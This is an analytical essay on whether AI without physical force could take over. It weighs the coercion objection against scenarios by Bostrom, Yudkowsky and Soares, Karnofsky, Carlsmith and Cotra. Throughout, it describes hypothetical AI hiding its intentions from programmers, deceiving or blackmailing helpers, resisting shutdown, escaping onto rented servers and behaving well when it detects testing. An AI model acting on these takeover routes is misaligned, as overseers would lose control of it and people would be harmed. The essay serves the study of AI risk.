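# Coercion and material limits in theories of AI takeover and AI-enabled power

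## The objection that power rests on force

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems decide what happens and humans can no longer stop them. Most people who worry about one have misaligned AI in mind, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Some picture a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Others picture many systems that are each very good at their jobs but not superintelligent. A related worry is that a small group of people might use AI that obeys them to seize power over everyone else.

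In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2024) summarises the usual case for taking takeover seriously. The argument is that some future AI systems will choose their actions to promote a goal, and will tend to collect money, resources and technology because these help with almost any goal. These systems may also outnumber people, outperform them at many tasks, and be built into military and economic systems that people have handed over. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that their goals leave room for human welfare. Bales does not think this argument is decisive, and he guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably.

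A common objection, the coercion objection, is that power ultimately rests on physical force, and software has no soldiers, factories or power stations. On this view, AI without its own means of force cannot dominate those who have them.

### The argument and its three versions

Hard power is the ability to use or threaten physical force, including the weapons and people needed to do so. The strongest form of the objection has three premises and a conclusion.

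1. When aims conflict and nothing else settles the matter, hard power settles it.
2. AI systems have no hard power of their own. States hold most of it and other people hold the rest.
3. The people who hold it would use it against an AI system that tried to rule them, and they would win.
4. So an AI system without its own means of force cannot dominate the people who have them.

People who make this objection can grant that AI may become clever, rich and persuasive. They argue that wealth depends on courts and police to protect it, and that a government that feels threatened can freeze an AI's accounts, void its contracts and seize its servers.

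The first premise has a long pedigree. The political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969), in *Reflections on Violence*, found writers from left to right agreeing on it. She quoted the sociologist C. Wright Mills, for whom "the ultimate kind of power is violence", and set beside him Mao's remark about power and the barrel of a gun. (She collected these statements in order to attack them.)

People mean at least three different things when they raise the objection, and an answer to one of them may leave the others standing.

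One version of the objection is that AI has no body and no weapons. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that policymakers should treat some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, next to people, states and firms. But the physical power it lists for AI consists of robots and software that runs physical equipment, while states have armies, police and control of infrastructure, and firms have industrial plant and logistics. It says AI's most obvious power at present lies in shaping information. This version of the objection describes only present equipment, however, and is already a little out of date, because Bales mentions military drones among the things AI systems operate, in practice or in prototype.

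A second version of the objection is that even if AI had some weapons, states have far more, mostly in their armies, and would use them. This requires states to have both superior strength and the will to fight. Bales suggests that people would try to shut the hostile system down and would use whatever AI they still controlled, which might narrow the gap in ability even if it was less sophisticated. They might also find allies among other AI systems, provided that no single system had a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. An AI system that attacked would therefore be taking a serious risk.

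The third version is that AI runs on compute, the chips and data centres on which developers train and run it, and people can switch these off or destroy them. The chips also wear out, and the supply chain behind them has chokepoints, stages controlled by so few parties that they can deny the product to others. These are material constraints, limits set by physical inputs such as energy, chips, machines, raw materials, labour or time. On this version, even an AI system with an army would be vulnerable if people could reach the machines it runs on, so they would not have to win a war to stop it. A technician at a circuit breaker might be enough, but the technician would have to know that something is wrong, know which machines matter, and be willing to act.

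### What force can and cannot get

In *Politics as a Vocation*, the sociologist Max Weber (1919) defined the state as the community that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate physical force within a territory. In his view, other people and institutions may use force only as far as the state permits. He quoted Trotsky's remark that every state is founded on force and agreed with it.

This supports the version of the objection about states, because a company that owns an AI system, or the system itself, could hold weapons only as long as the state allowed it. But Weber added in the same passage that force is neither the normal nor the only means of the state. He then argued that to keep their position, rulers need a staff that obeys and the material goods that physical violence requires, such as money, buildings, vehicles and war material.

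The staff obey partly because they think the ruler is legitimate, whether out of custom, devotion to a leader or belief in legal rules. They also obey for pay and honour, and Weber called the fear of losing these the final and decisive basis of their solidarity with the ruler. Their bargaining power also depends on who owns the equipment. A feudal vassal brought his own arms and provisions to war, so his lord depended on his loyalty. In a modern state, no official owns the money he pays out or the war machines he controls. Modern enforcers (the soldiers, police and officials whose obedience turns an order into force) therefore have less to bargain with than a vassal had, though they can still refuse to obey.

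Force can also be used in two ways. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his book *Arms and Influence*, Thomas Schelling separated brute force from coercion. Brute force is taking or destroying something directly, whether or not the target complies. Coercion is threatening harm to get someone to act, and it works only if the target complies. Schelling's example is the American wars against the Comanches, in which hunting them down to exterminate them was brute force and raiding their villages to make them behave was coercion, though the suffering might look much the same.

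Coercion requires more than it seems to. The target must have something to lose and know which behaviour will bring on the harm. It must also believe that compliance will avert the harm, since it has no reason to yield if the harm will come anyway. The two sides' interests can't be wholly opposed, because there must be some outcome that both prefer to the punishment. Schelling observed that a driver can bluff another driver at a crossroads, but that the threat of damage will not work against an unmanned vehicle.

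Brute force doesn't depend on any of these conditions, but it can achieve only what requires no cooperation from its target. It can be used to exclude, expel or kill people, but not to make them work. Even a police officer walking a prisoner to jail relies on the prisoner to move his own legs, using a hold that hurts until he does.

When applied to AI, the objection has to distinguish brute force from coercion. Cutting the power to a data centre is brute force, and it works regardless of what the system wants. Threatening to cut the power is coercion, and it could fail against a system that did not value its own continued running, or that expected a shutdown whatever it did. Threats might still work if they were aimed at the people the system depends on. Schelling noted that the bombs that fell on London in 1940 were meant to terrify Londoners, but their effect on Churchill's government was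 lost working hours. Similarly, a state could threaten the engineers who keep a system running, and the effect on the system would be a loss of maintenance.

An AI system that wanted human labour would have to pay, persuade or threaten people, but one that wanted only land or metal could take it by brute force.

### Why force needs obedience

In his eighteenth-century essay *Of the First Principles of Government*, David Hume found it surprising that the few govern the many so easily. He argued that the governed always have force on their side because they outnumber their governors, so the governors "have nothing to support them but opinion".

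Hume used "opinion" to mean three beliefs: that the government is broadly useful, that it has a right to rule, and that property belongs to those who hold it. He answered the objection that people obey out of fear by arguing that this fear depends on other people's obedience, real or presumed. One man's bodily strength reaches only a small way, so a tyrant is frightening because others will act on his word, or because each subject presumes that the others will. That obedience, or the presumption of it, needs its own explanation. Hume thought a ruler needs the assent of the people who hold the weapons, but not of every subject. A sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome might drive his harmless subjects like cattle, but he had to lead the soldiers around him, his mamluks or his praetorian guard, "like men, by their opinion".

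Arendt addressed the objection that numbers count for less against tanks than they did in Hume's day. She noted that revolutions kept happening even though theorists had been saying since the start of the twentieth century that better weapons made them less and less likely. She argued that the gap between a state's weapons and a crowd's had always been so large that improvements made hardly any difference. In a contest of violence against violence, the government always wins as long as soldiers and police obey. Once they stop, the weapons change hands, and in the Hungarian Revolution this sometimes took a few hours.

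She built a distinction on this. Violence relies on instruments, and up to a point it can do without numbers. Power always needs numbers, because it consists in people acting together and lending their support. An armed robber can get instant obedience from one person, but no government has ever lived on violence alone. Even a totalitarian ruler needs the secret police and its informers. Slave-owners, whom their slaves outnumbered, depended on solidarity among themselves. When De Gaulle turned to his generals during the French unrest of 1968, what he obtained from them was support, and he paid for it with concessions. (Students of coups look at the same thing, whether the rest of the army will go along.)

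In *On Violence*, the book that grew out of the essay, Arendt wrote that violence can destroy power but is "utterly incapable of creating it", a line discussed in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Weakening of Power Through Violence* (2011). The philosopher Richard Bernstein points out in *Violence* that she thought violence would almost certainly win a head-on clash with power, and that Gandhi's methods would have ended in massacre against Stalin or Hitler. A united population can still lose to an army that obeys orders. Her evidence shows that rulers who use force depend on the army's obedience, but not that the army will stop obeying.

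This weakens the objection's first premise. Hard power settles conflicts only for someone whom enforcers obey, so it is not the foundation of power. The same point greatly weakens the complaint that AI has no body. A president's physical strength matters very little in government, and the force he commands comes from other people's willingness to follow instructions.

Hume's view that authority rests on opinion doesn't rescue the theory of takeover, however, because a similar objection applies to opinion. AI lacks the enforcers that human rulers have, and it also lacks a long history, which Hume thought was enough by itself to give a government a claim to obedience. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue that whatever authority AI has is brittle and borrowed from the institutions that delegate decisions to it. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to grade pupils whose exams it had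 cancelled. The algorithm systematically marked down pupils from disadvantaged schools, the public protested, and ministers went back to teachers' assessments without anyone having to use force. One episode with a simple grading program is weak evidence about more capable systems, but it fits Hume's account, because the algorithm lost its authority when it lost public support.

Arendt thought that only robot soldiers could overturn the advantage of power over violence. She wrote that they could "eliminate the human factor completely" and might let one man with a push-button destroy whomever he pleased. Roger Berkowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and Total Domination* (2022) connects the passage with AI and with authoritarian regimes that rely on violence because they lack support.

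The exception makes the coercion objection's two premises hard to hold together. As long as force needs human enforcers, power depends on their obedience, and the first premise is false as stated. If machines can replace the enforcers, the first premise becomes true, because whoever controls the machines no longer needs anyone's assent. But the second premise is then doubtful, because an AI system might control machines that fight without people. The best remaining defence is that replacing the enforcers takes time and materials. Somebody has to build, fuel and repair the robots, and human enforcers are still around while that happens.

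### AI gaining power and people losing it

Even if AI systems become powerful, showing that people lose power as a result takes a further step, which is the subject of Bales's paper. He distinguishes power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things, from power-over, the ability to get someone else to do what they otherwise would not.

Power-over can by its nature leave someone worse off, because if one party holds it illegitimately, another party is subject to it. Power-to need not leave anyone worse off. In Bales's example, a researcher cures cancer and grows rich, while other people gain from better health. The argument that AI will seek power is about power-to, because it rests on what is useful for reaching goals. So it is a mistake to reason that AI will gain power, that one party's gain is another's loss, and that humans will therefore lose, because the first step is about power-to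 and the second is about power-over.

People might also suffer several kinds of loss. Bales uses "domination" for AI holding illegitimate power over people, and he concentrates on cases where it uses that power. Incapacitation means that people can no longer build decent everyday lives, with food, shelter and social ties. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses influence over the shape of civilisation, and this comes closest to AI takeover as defined above.

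An AI system might want power over people for their labour, or to stop them from interfering. Both motives apply only in what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone, where AI is strong enough to control people but still has something to gain or fear from them. Even in that zone, trade may serve the AI better than force. Nations often benefit from each other's labour through trade because war is destructive and uncertain, and an AI system that faced human retaliation could prefer trade for the same reason. Bales thinks the case for domination is most straightforward if force works better than trade, but he considers it far from inevitable that it does. The coercion objection strengthens this doubt, because trade becomes more attractive the more damage people could do in a fight.

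Power-to can hurt people even when no one gives them orders. If an AI system took most of the land, energy and raw materials, for example, people could lose the means of living well. How likely this is depends largely on whether some systems have what Bales calls broadly-scoped goals, which cover long periods and large scales and which more resources always help to achieve. A system asked for one piece of stock-trading advice within the next minute has little use for vast resources.

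In one of his scenarios, people keep weapons destructive enough, and well enough protected, to hit back after any attack. AI systems might then take the rest of the galaxy but leave the Earth alone, because the losses from seizing it would be too great. Human force would have protected the Earth, but people would still have no say in most of what civilisation becomes. The scenario is remote, but the same limit applies in more familiar cases, because a deterrent protects only what its owner would fight over.

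Bales concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment follow only from very strong assumptions about AI, that the arguments for those assumptions are speculative, and that the matter is unsettled.

### Four replies to the objection

People who still think that AI, or someone using it, could come to dominate everyone else have four replies open to them.

1. AI could acquire force. It might gain control of weapons, robots and factories, or people might hand them over.
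2. Force depends on cooperation that AI can replace or win. Machines could do the work of enforcers, or enforcers could come to obey an AI system or the person who controls it.
3. Domination need not use force. Bales mentions economic levers and social manipulation as possible means.
4. People may be unable to afford using force against AI they depend on. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe organisations that redesign their procedures around an AI system until removing it becomes highly disruptive.

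## A superintelligence that starts with only a network connection

The oldest takeover scenario starts with an AI that has no weapons, robots or property. It runs on other people's computers and can send messages over a network. The scenario therefore accepts the premise of one version of the coercion objection, that AI has no body. Its proponents have to explain how the system would get physical work done, first while people could still switch it off and later while they were trying to switch it off.

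### Bostrom's phases and the work in each

The philosopher Nick Bostrom presented the best-known version of this scenario in *Superintelligence* (2014). A reader's summary of the relevant chapter, Productivity Readers' *Superintelligence* (2020), describes three phases, which begin once the AI does most of the work of improving itself.

During recursive self-improvement, each gain in ability helps the AI make the next one, and by the end it is strongly superintelligent. The physical work is to keep a data centre powered, cooled and repaired, and to install any extra chips. The developer's staff do this as part of their normal jobs, so the AI doesn't have to trick or threaten anyone.

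During covert preparation, the AI works out how to reach its long-term goals and may hide its intentions from its programmers so that they do not shut it down. At this stage, somebody has to act outside the data centre, for example by renting a building, signing for deliveries or running laboratory equipment. The AI could hire people to do this work, or deceive them about its purpose.

During overt implementation, the AI is so capable that it no longer needs to hide. It now has to stop people from cutting its power, and helpers it deceived may stop helping once they learn the truth. So the AI needs force that does not depend on those helpers, either from existing machines under its control or from new technology it prepared earlier.

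Bostrom credits the AI with what he calls cognitive superpowers. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, summarises them in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). They include improving AI, breaking into software, manipulating people, making money, planning, and developing weapons that are quick and cheap to build but strong enough to defeat armies. An AI could do most of this over a network, but a person or machine would still have to build the weapons.

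Bostrom thought that people could predict the broad result without knowing the means, at least if the AI had no intellectual equals and nobody had arranged effective safety measures. This has some merit, since a beginner can predict losing to a chess grandmaster without predicting a single move. But a grandmaster moves his own pieces, while the AI in this scenario has to find people or machines to carry out its plans.

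### Hired people, deceived people and robots

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, describe a similar scenario in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they think losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. The middle part of the book tells a story of how that might happen, and Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* notes that they offer the story only as an example.

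They argue that an AI isn't confined to its owner's servers as long as it can reach users or the internet. It could pay, blackmail or trick people into acting for it, or just ask them. A page of the book's online supplement, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, compares it to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. When OpenAI turned off GPT-4o, a chatbot model that tended to flatter people, many users demanded it back, although the model had not tried to organise them. Another language model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist.

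These examples show that people will act on what software tells them when the stakes are low. Nobody at the parade risked prison or had to keep helping after learning the truth. The crime boss is closer to what the scenario requires, but he already has an organisation on the outside. Its members expect each other to obey him, much as Hume said of a tyrant's subjects. An AI without followers would have to create that expectation secretly and from nothing.

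Each kind of helper also has a weakness. Paid helpers need money, which a government can freeze. The critic James Fodor adds that an AI with its own territory might avoid having its money frozen, but would then face blockade and sanctions. Blackmail is coercion, so it fails if the target goes to the police. Deceived helpers are useful only until they find out. Fodor also doubts that an AI speaking through text or video could win the kind of loyalty that Napoleon did, and he thinks a human front man would make the AI dependent on him. Some people have ruled from behind the throne, but they lost their power whenever the official rulers stopped listening to them.

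Robots would remove some of this dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares think that software limits today's robots more than hardware does, so a capable AI could make good use of robots that people had already built. It might take control of them by hacking or deception, or a company might put it in charge of a fleet. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a superintelligence might not need robots at all, only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. It would then depend on only two or three willing or deceived people, but this assumes that they could make something powerful enough to replace an army.

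The AI also has to keep running after it takes over. AI Impacts, a research group, published an argument that an AI that killed everyone would probably doom itself, because people run the power stations and make the spare parts. In Asterisk's interview *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra uses "self-sufficient AI" for systems with enough factories, mines and robots to do without human labour. Until an AI has those, it needs people alive and working, so it has to pay, persuade or threaten them.

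### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Karnofsky thinks the danger doesn't depend on superintelligence. He imagines AI systems that are only about as capable as people, each able to do whatever a person can do working remotely from a computer. He argues that they could still win if there were enough of them and they coordinated.

His estimate of how many copies there could be starts from a report by Cotra on how much computing power such a system would take to train and run. He assumes that training takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running several hundred million copies for a year each. That is over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age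 population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware and work out how to run more copies on the same chips.

The number of copies is this large because training the system takes far more computing power than running it. There would be 30 million copies instead of 300 million if each took ten times as much computing power to run, and 300,000 if training took a thousandth as much. Karnofsky chose figures for a system that arrives around 2036, and he says Cotra's central assumptions would make the population larger. He also simplifies by treating the AI as a single system from a single training run.

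The number of agents that companies run at once in 2026 can't by itself confirm or refute this. Karnofsky's figure is the number of copies that the hardware could run after a training run far in the future, and each copy can do the whole job of a skilled remote worker. A million agents running at once wouldn't be equivalent to a million such workers if the agents lost track of long tasks or needed people to correct them. More useful evidence would be how much computing power it takes to replace one worker, and whether large groups of agents can pursue a common plan without people noticing.

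Running many copies also takes space and electricity. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second and draws up to 700 watts. Running 300 million copies would take some 30 million such chips and more than 20 gigawatts, about the output of twenty large nuclear reactors. Better chips would greatly reduce these requirements, but most of the copies would still run in a few enormous, company-owned buildings that anyone can find.

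Karnofsky accepts that if people realised what the AIs were doing, they could attack or shut down the places where most of the servers are. So he thinks the AIs would need at least one "AI headquarters", meaning property where they could safely run servers and factories and build military equipment. Human allies might rent or buy it for them. The AIs might instead take over a company's servers while appearing to do the company's work, or make a deal with a government. If they already operated drones and other weapons, they might be able to defend a piece of territory.

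A headquarters could be fairly modest, and might be underground. But one with a hundredth of the original computing power would hold about 3 million copies and, on H100s, would draw over 200 megawatts. The smaller the hideout, the fewer copies it could hold and the weaker the argument from numbers. Karnofsky answers that a headquarters might not need to stay hidden, because it could build up enough weapons and allies that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. To deter governments this way, the AIs would have to acquire their hard power before anyone was alarmed enough to stop them.

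He also considers a world in which people restrict human-level AI to a tiny share of the available computers. The researcher Carl Shulman calls the spare hardware in such a world "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single escaped system could copy itself onto rented servers, and to an observer this might look like a trading firm at work.

Karnofsky compares the AIs in his scenario to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. It would be strange not to worry about such a planet, but the people under attack could not unplug its inhabitants, as they might be able to unplug AIs.

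### Why self-copying machines would matter so much

Molecular nanotechnology would build things by placing molecules, or even single atoms, in exact positions. The engineer Eric Drexler set out the idea in his book *Nanosystems* (1992). The technology's most ambitious product would be a tiny factory that can make many different things, including copies of itself.

*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another page of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, argues that biology shows this is possible. Algae are solar-powered machines a few thousandths of a millimetre across that can double their numbers in less than a day. They contain ribosomes, which build proteins from genetic instructions. Evolution works by small changes that each have to be immediately useful, so Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers could do much better. On Drexler's calculations, which they consider conservative, artificial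 factories could double every hour, run on sunlight and air, and join together to build things as large as power stations.

This technology would help a takeover so much because the machines would keep doubling. One gram that doubled every hour would pass a billion tonnes after fifty hours, if materials and energy held out. An AI would need people only to make the first gram. After that, it would no longer depend on suppliers, workers or chokepoints, and it could use brute force without enforcers. Yudkowsky and Soares think a lead of only a few months would let the first AI with this technology destroy all its competitors, human or artificial.

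The grantmaker Open Philanthropy likewise concluded that the technology could let someone produce weapons at scale from an extremely small manufacturing base. It also found little consensus about whether the technology is feasible or when, if ever, anyone might develop it.

### The chemistry and the laboratory time

The most detailed criticism comes from a computational physicist who writes as titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*. The title uses Yudkowsky's phrase for self-copying machines made of diamond-like material. titotal looked at scientists' attempts at the first steps towards building with such material.

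The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group made up almost entirely of theorists, began work in the early 2000s. It hoped to assemble complex structures in large quantities by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. One of its papers simulated what looks like the simplest possible task, placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface with the tip of a tool and then withdrawing the tool.

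At that scale a tool has to bond to its cargo and then break the bond, because it can't grip and let go. titotal compares this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each one and ripping it away. In the simulations, a tool tipped with germanium failed four times out of five, and one tipped with silicon failed every time, because the carbon tended to come back up with the tool. Two tools that touched could also fuse and become useless. A later paper reported success every time in a better simulation, which titotal finds hard to believe.

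The collaboration had one experimental team, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at Nottingham. It spent ten months working with diamond and got a few poor images of the surface, which weren't good enough to show whether an atom had landed where it should. The team switched to silicon, which is easier to prepare, and eventually made a mechanical switch at the atomic scale. titotal guesses that nanofactories are at least sixty years away at the present rate of research, if they are possible at all. Forecasts in this field have a poor record, however, and in 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that the technology would arrive by 2010.

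Other designs would face other limits. *Grey goo is unlikely*, an essay on self-copying nanomachines, notes that a machine made largely of something rare can't easily find more of it, and that a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria. A machine made only from the elements in air would avoid that shortage, but it couldn't contain metals.

None of this shows what a superintelligence could do, but titotal argues that it would still need time. Good simulations can take days or weeks even on large computer clusters, and people have to order parts, prepare samples and work out why the last experiment failed. Fodor similarly argues that new technologies need special materials, precise manufacturing and repeated tests, however clever the designer is. Fodor's example is the F-35 fighter, which took about fifteen years to get from initial design to production at scale.

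Yudkowsky and Soares think that designing nanotechnology mostly takes thinking, and that testing needn't take very long. They expect a superintelligence to think at least 10,000 times as fast as a person. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they suggest that it could run many tests at once and separate the results afterwards, or build equipment that runs each test much faster.

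Suppose a project would take people ten years, nine spent thinking and one spent waiting for equipment. Thinking 10,000 times as fast would cut the nine years to about eight hours, but the project would still take a year. Running tests in parallel shortens the wait only where one test doesn't depend on the result of another. Faster equipment would also shorten it, but someone has to build that equipment first. So the dispute is largely about how much of the work has to happen in sequence in the physical world, which nobody has measured for a technology that doesn't exist.

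In the comments, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo pressed titotal on whether a million superintelligences could do it within a few years. Kokotajlo put the chance of some very powerful nanofactory at about 50%, but only 5% for one made of diamond-like material. titotal thought it very likely that something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria could be made from some material, but still guessed that the million superintelligences would not manage it in that time. Both said their numbers were guesses.

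They also disagreed about who would do the laboratory work. titotal argued that an AI working in secret would have to choose between human staff, who work at human speed, and an automated laboratory, which people would need years to build. Kokotajlo replied that he wasn't assuming secrecy, and that a million superintelligences "with an obedient human nation of servants" could build such a laboratory in a year or two. titotal asked why nobody in that nation would warn the rest of the world.

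I think titotal has the stronger argument, at least on the coercion objection. Nanotechnology was attractive because an AI that had it would no longer need obedient people. But if the AI needs an obedient nation to develop the technology, it has to find a way to make people obey first.

### Whether any one technology is essential

Yudkowsky and Soares say their argument doesn't depend on nanotechnology. The takeover story in their book deliberately leaves out any general ability to build with atomic precision. They think humanity would lose to a superintelligence anyway, and that nanotechnology only illustrates how far human technology is from the limits of what's possible. In their view, a superintelligence needs just one workable way of building something, even if a thousand others may fail.

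Their critics partly agree. In a later comment on the diamondoid essay, titotal said it examined one proposed method and was never meant to refute AI risk as a whole. Drexler thinks AI's success in designing proteins has reopened a path to molecular machines, as he writes in AI Prospects' *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*. But he says readers can largely set this aside for now, because other physical abilities that AI makes possible have much the same implications.

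However, the reply makes the argument harder to test, because if every technology is only an example, showing that one of them won't work barely weakens the argument. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* argues that people have thought carefully about how good AI might become but not about how hard particular technologies would be to develop. It recommends choosing one technology, stating exactly what the AIs can do and what equipment they have, and working out what developing it would require.

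Having many routes also helps less if they all fail for the same reason. Five independent routes with a 20% chance each would give about a 67% chance that at least one works. But if every route needs the same secret laboratory, and it has a 30% chance of staying secret, the chance of success can't exceed 30%, however many routes there are. Hacking, persuasion, new weapons and robots are different abilities, but most versions of the scenario need some physical preparation that nobody stops. The reply is therefore much stronger against a critic who refutes one weapon than against one who doubts that the preparation would go unstopped.

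### What changes if takeover is difficult

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's framework shows how much else in the argument depends on takeover being easy. In it, an AI will rationally try to take over only if three kinds of condition hold. The AI must be able to make and carry out plans, and must recognise takeover as an option. It must care about outcomes in the world over a long enough period for a takeover to be worthwhile. Its incentives must also favour trying.

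The incentives depend on how likely the attempt is to succeed, how much the AI wants what success would bring, how bad failure would be, what it could get by behaving well, and whether it has inhibitions about the steps involved, such as lying or killing. A simplified version fits in one line. Let S be the value of success to the AI, F the value of failure and B the value of its best peaceful alternative, with any inhibitions already counted in S and F. If p is the chance of success, the AI gains by trying when

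p × S + (1 − p) × F > B, or equivalently p > (B − F) / (S − F).

Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to the AI and a failed one is worth 0. If behaving well is worth 90, the AI should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 90%. If behaving well is worth 20, that threshold drops to 20%. When success is nearly certain, the value of failure, F, hardly matters, and the AI should try if it prefers success to behaving well even slightly.

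Carlsmith thinks the classic argument relies heavily on that last case. He recalls Bostrom's example of an AI that is tasked with making at least one paperclip and takes over the world so it can keep checking that it has succeeded. A gain that small could justify a takeover only if the takeover had almost no downside for the AI.

The number of routes to takeover also affects how well training can prevent it. If people manage to give an AI a strong aversion to killing, for example, a system with many options can find a way to take over that doesn't trigger that aversion. If the only workable routes involve breaking into data centres and lying to people, fairly crude training against both might be enough. That assumes the training works, which Carlsmith treats as an open question.

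The same inequality can express the coercion objection. Armies and off-switches lower p, and the threat of shutdown can lower F. Schelling's condition that compliance must avert the harm is a condition on B. If people will shut the AI down or retrain it even if it complies, B is low and the AI has little to lose by attempting a takeover.

Carlsmith doesn't conclude that people are safe, and he thinks the situation would be extremely frightening if some AI could take over easily by many routes. But weaker systems will probably come first, and they would face real trade-offs. He hopes people could use these weaker systems to improve security and safety research before the stronger ones arrive.

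### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) discusses three cases in which a small force beat a much larger one without an overwhelming technological advantage. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and brought down the Aztec empire in two years. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513.

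Kokotajlo attributes these men's success to somewhat better technology and better strategy and diplomacy, much of it learned from earlier expeditions. He infers that an AI might need only to be about as far ahead of its rivals as Cortés was of his, and that it wouldn't need godlike weapons or irresistible powers of persuasion. He warns that he isn't a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI.

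The numbers are much larger when allies are included. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors at the final assault on the Aztec capital. The Spanish made up roughly 1% of his army, and the rest had joined because they resented Aztec rule. Pizarro arrived during an Inca civil war. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, a history textbook, describes how he captured the emperor Atahualpa although an army of some 40,000 men was nearby, then used the empire's internal conflicts to find allies on the way to Cuzco. It reports that historians attribute the conquests to a combination of audacity, firepower, horses and divisions within the two empires.

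The conquests support the idea that someone with few troops can win the obedience of many. Kokotajlo draws a similar lesson. He suggests imagining a war in which only one side has AI advisers. That side wins, and the advisers somehow end up in charge. This leaves much of how they would take charge unexplained. Cortés's allies could see that he had soldiers of his own, and the Spanish still had an army when they broke their treaties. An AI adviser that lost the trust of its human allies might have no way to make them obey, unless it had acquired weapons or they had become unable to manage without it.

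Disease also complicates the argument. Smallpox killed people on all sides in Mexico, and plague had devastated the Inca empire before Pizarro reached the emperor. When readers raised this, Kokotajlo limited his claim to "times of chaos & disruption". He dropped that limit after reading three long books on the subject. His best evidence is Afonso, who succeeded without help from plague or civil war, against enemies who sometimes had more cannons than he did.

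But Afonso also had more support from home than the other two, had better ships, and was only trying to take and hold ports. His is the only one of the three cases without an epidemic, and also the only one in which nobody conquered an empire. It shows that a small force can seize valuable positions without the help of disease, but it is much weaker evidence that a small force can subdue millions of healthy, united people.

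All three men also arrived with ships, armour and guns. A commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI objects that Europeans who had landed in the Americas without modern tools or weapons would have needed decades to make them. An AI that starts with only a network connection is more like those Europeans than like Cortés, but it would start in a world already full of machines it might learn to control.

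## Armed forces that come to depend on AI

In some scenarios, armed forces put AI in charge of their weapons for reasons of their own and later find that they can't take control back. This gives AI an easier start than a network connection alone, because it doesn't have to steal, build or buy weapons. People who describe these scenarios can agree that hard power settles conflicts, and dispute only the premise that AI will have none.

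Hume and Arendt argued that rulers depend on their soldiers' obedience, and Arendt thought only robot soldiers could end that dependence. If armies replaced soldiers with machines, an AI that came to direct those machines wouldn't have to win anyone's loyalty.

### Why an army might hand over control

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as the police need cars to catch criminals in cars. This has already begun in software, where AI can find so many security flaws that developers need AI to find and patch them in time. Cotra expects auditors to need AI to catch faster and subtler fraud. If intelligent drones could hunt down anyone anywhere, the police might need drones of their own. She thinks every country's military would eventually depend entirely on AI to defend against other countries'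 AI-run militaries.

Suppose two rival states both require an officer to approve every shot. If one drops the requirement, its drones can react before the other side's officers have approved a shot. The slower state then has a strong reason to drop it too, even if both would have preferred to keep the officers. After some years, the people who knew how to fight without AI have retired, and nobody has bought equipment for doing so. A state that switched off its AI would then lose to a rival that kept using it.

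Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who works at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, calls the end of this process a "battlefield singularity", the point at which war moves faster than people can think. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025, he said the incentives for speed would eventually push people out of the decisions, but he expected this to take decades.

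A simple inequality shows when handing over control would look worthwhile to a state. Let G be the military advantage it expects to gain, q the chance it gives to its AI turning against it, and L what it would lose if that happened. Handing over looks worthwhile only if

G > q × L.

If losing control of the army would be a thousand times as bad as the advantage is good, the state should refuse unless it puts q below 0.1%. A modest gain in speed during peacetime might be that small compared with the loss. But a state that expects to lose a war without AI might count G as almost as large as L, and could then accept even a high q.

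The state's estimate of q could also be badly wrong. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a warning from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that AI systems can realise that people are testing them. He says they already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. A misaligned system that did this well would look safe to the army deciding whether to trust it.

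Dependence on AI is not enough for a takeover, because the AI systems would also need goals that led them to attempt one. Cotra therefore adds the premise that developers will probably train all these systems in broadly similar ways, and that this training could easily create incentives to undermine human control. If the AI systems running the American and Chinese militaries were both severely misaligned, they might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if they had different goals. This happens in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might develop. Cotra separately worries about a company whose AI obeys its chief executive.

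AI systems in that position could use the weapons directly, which would be brute force. They could also coerce the government by threatening to stop defending the country. This threat would work as long as the government feared its rivals more than its own AI.

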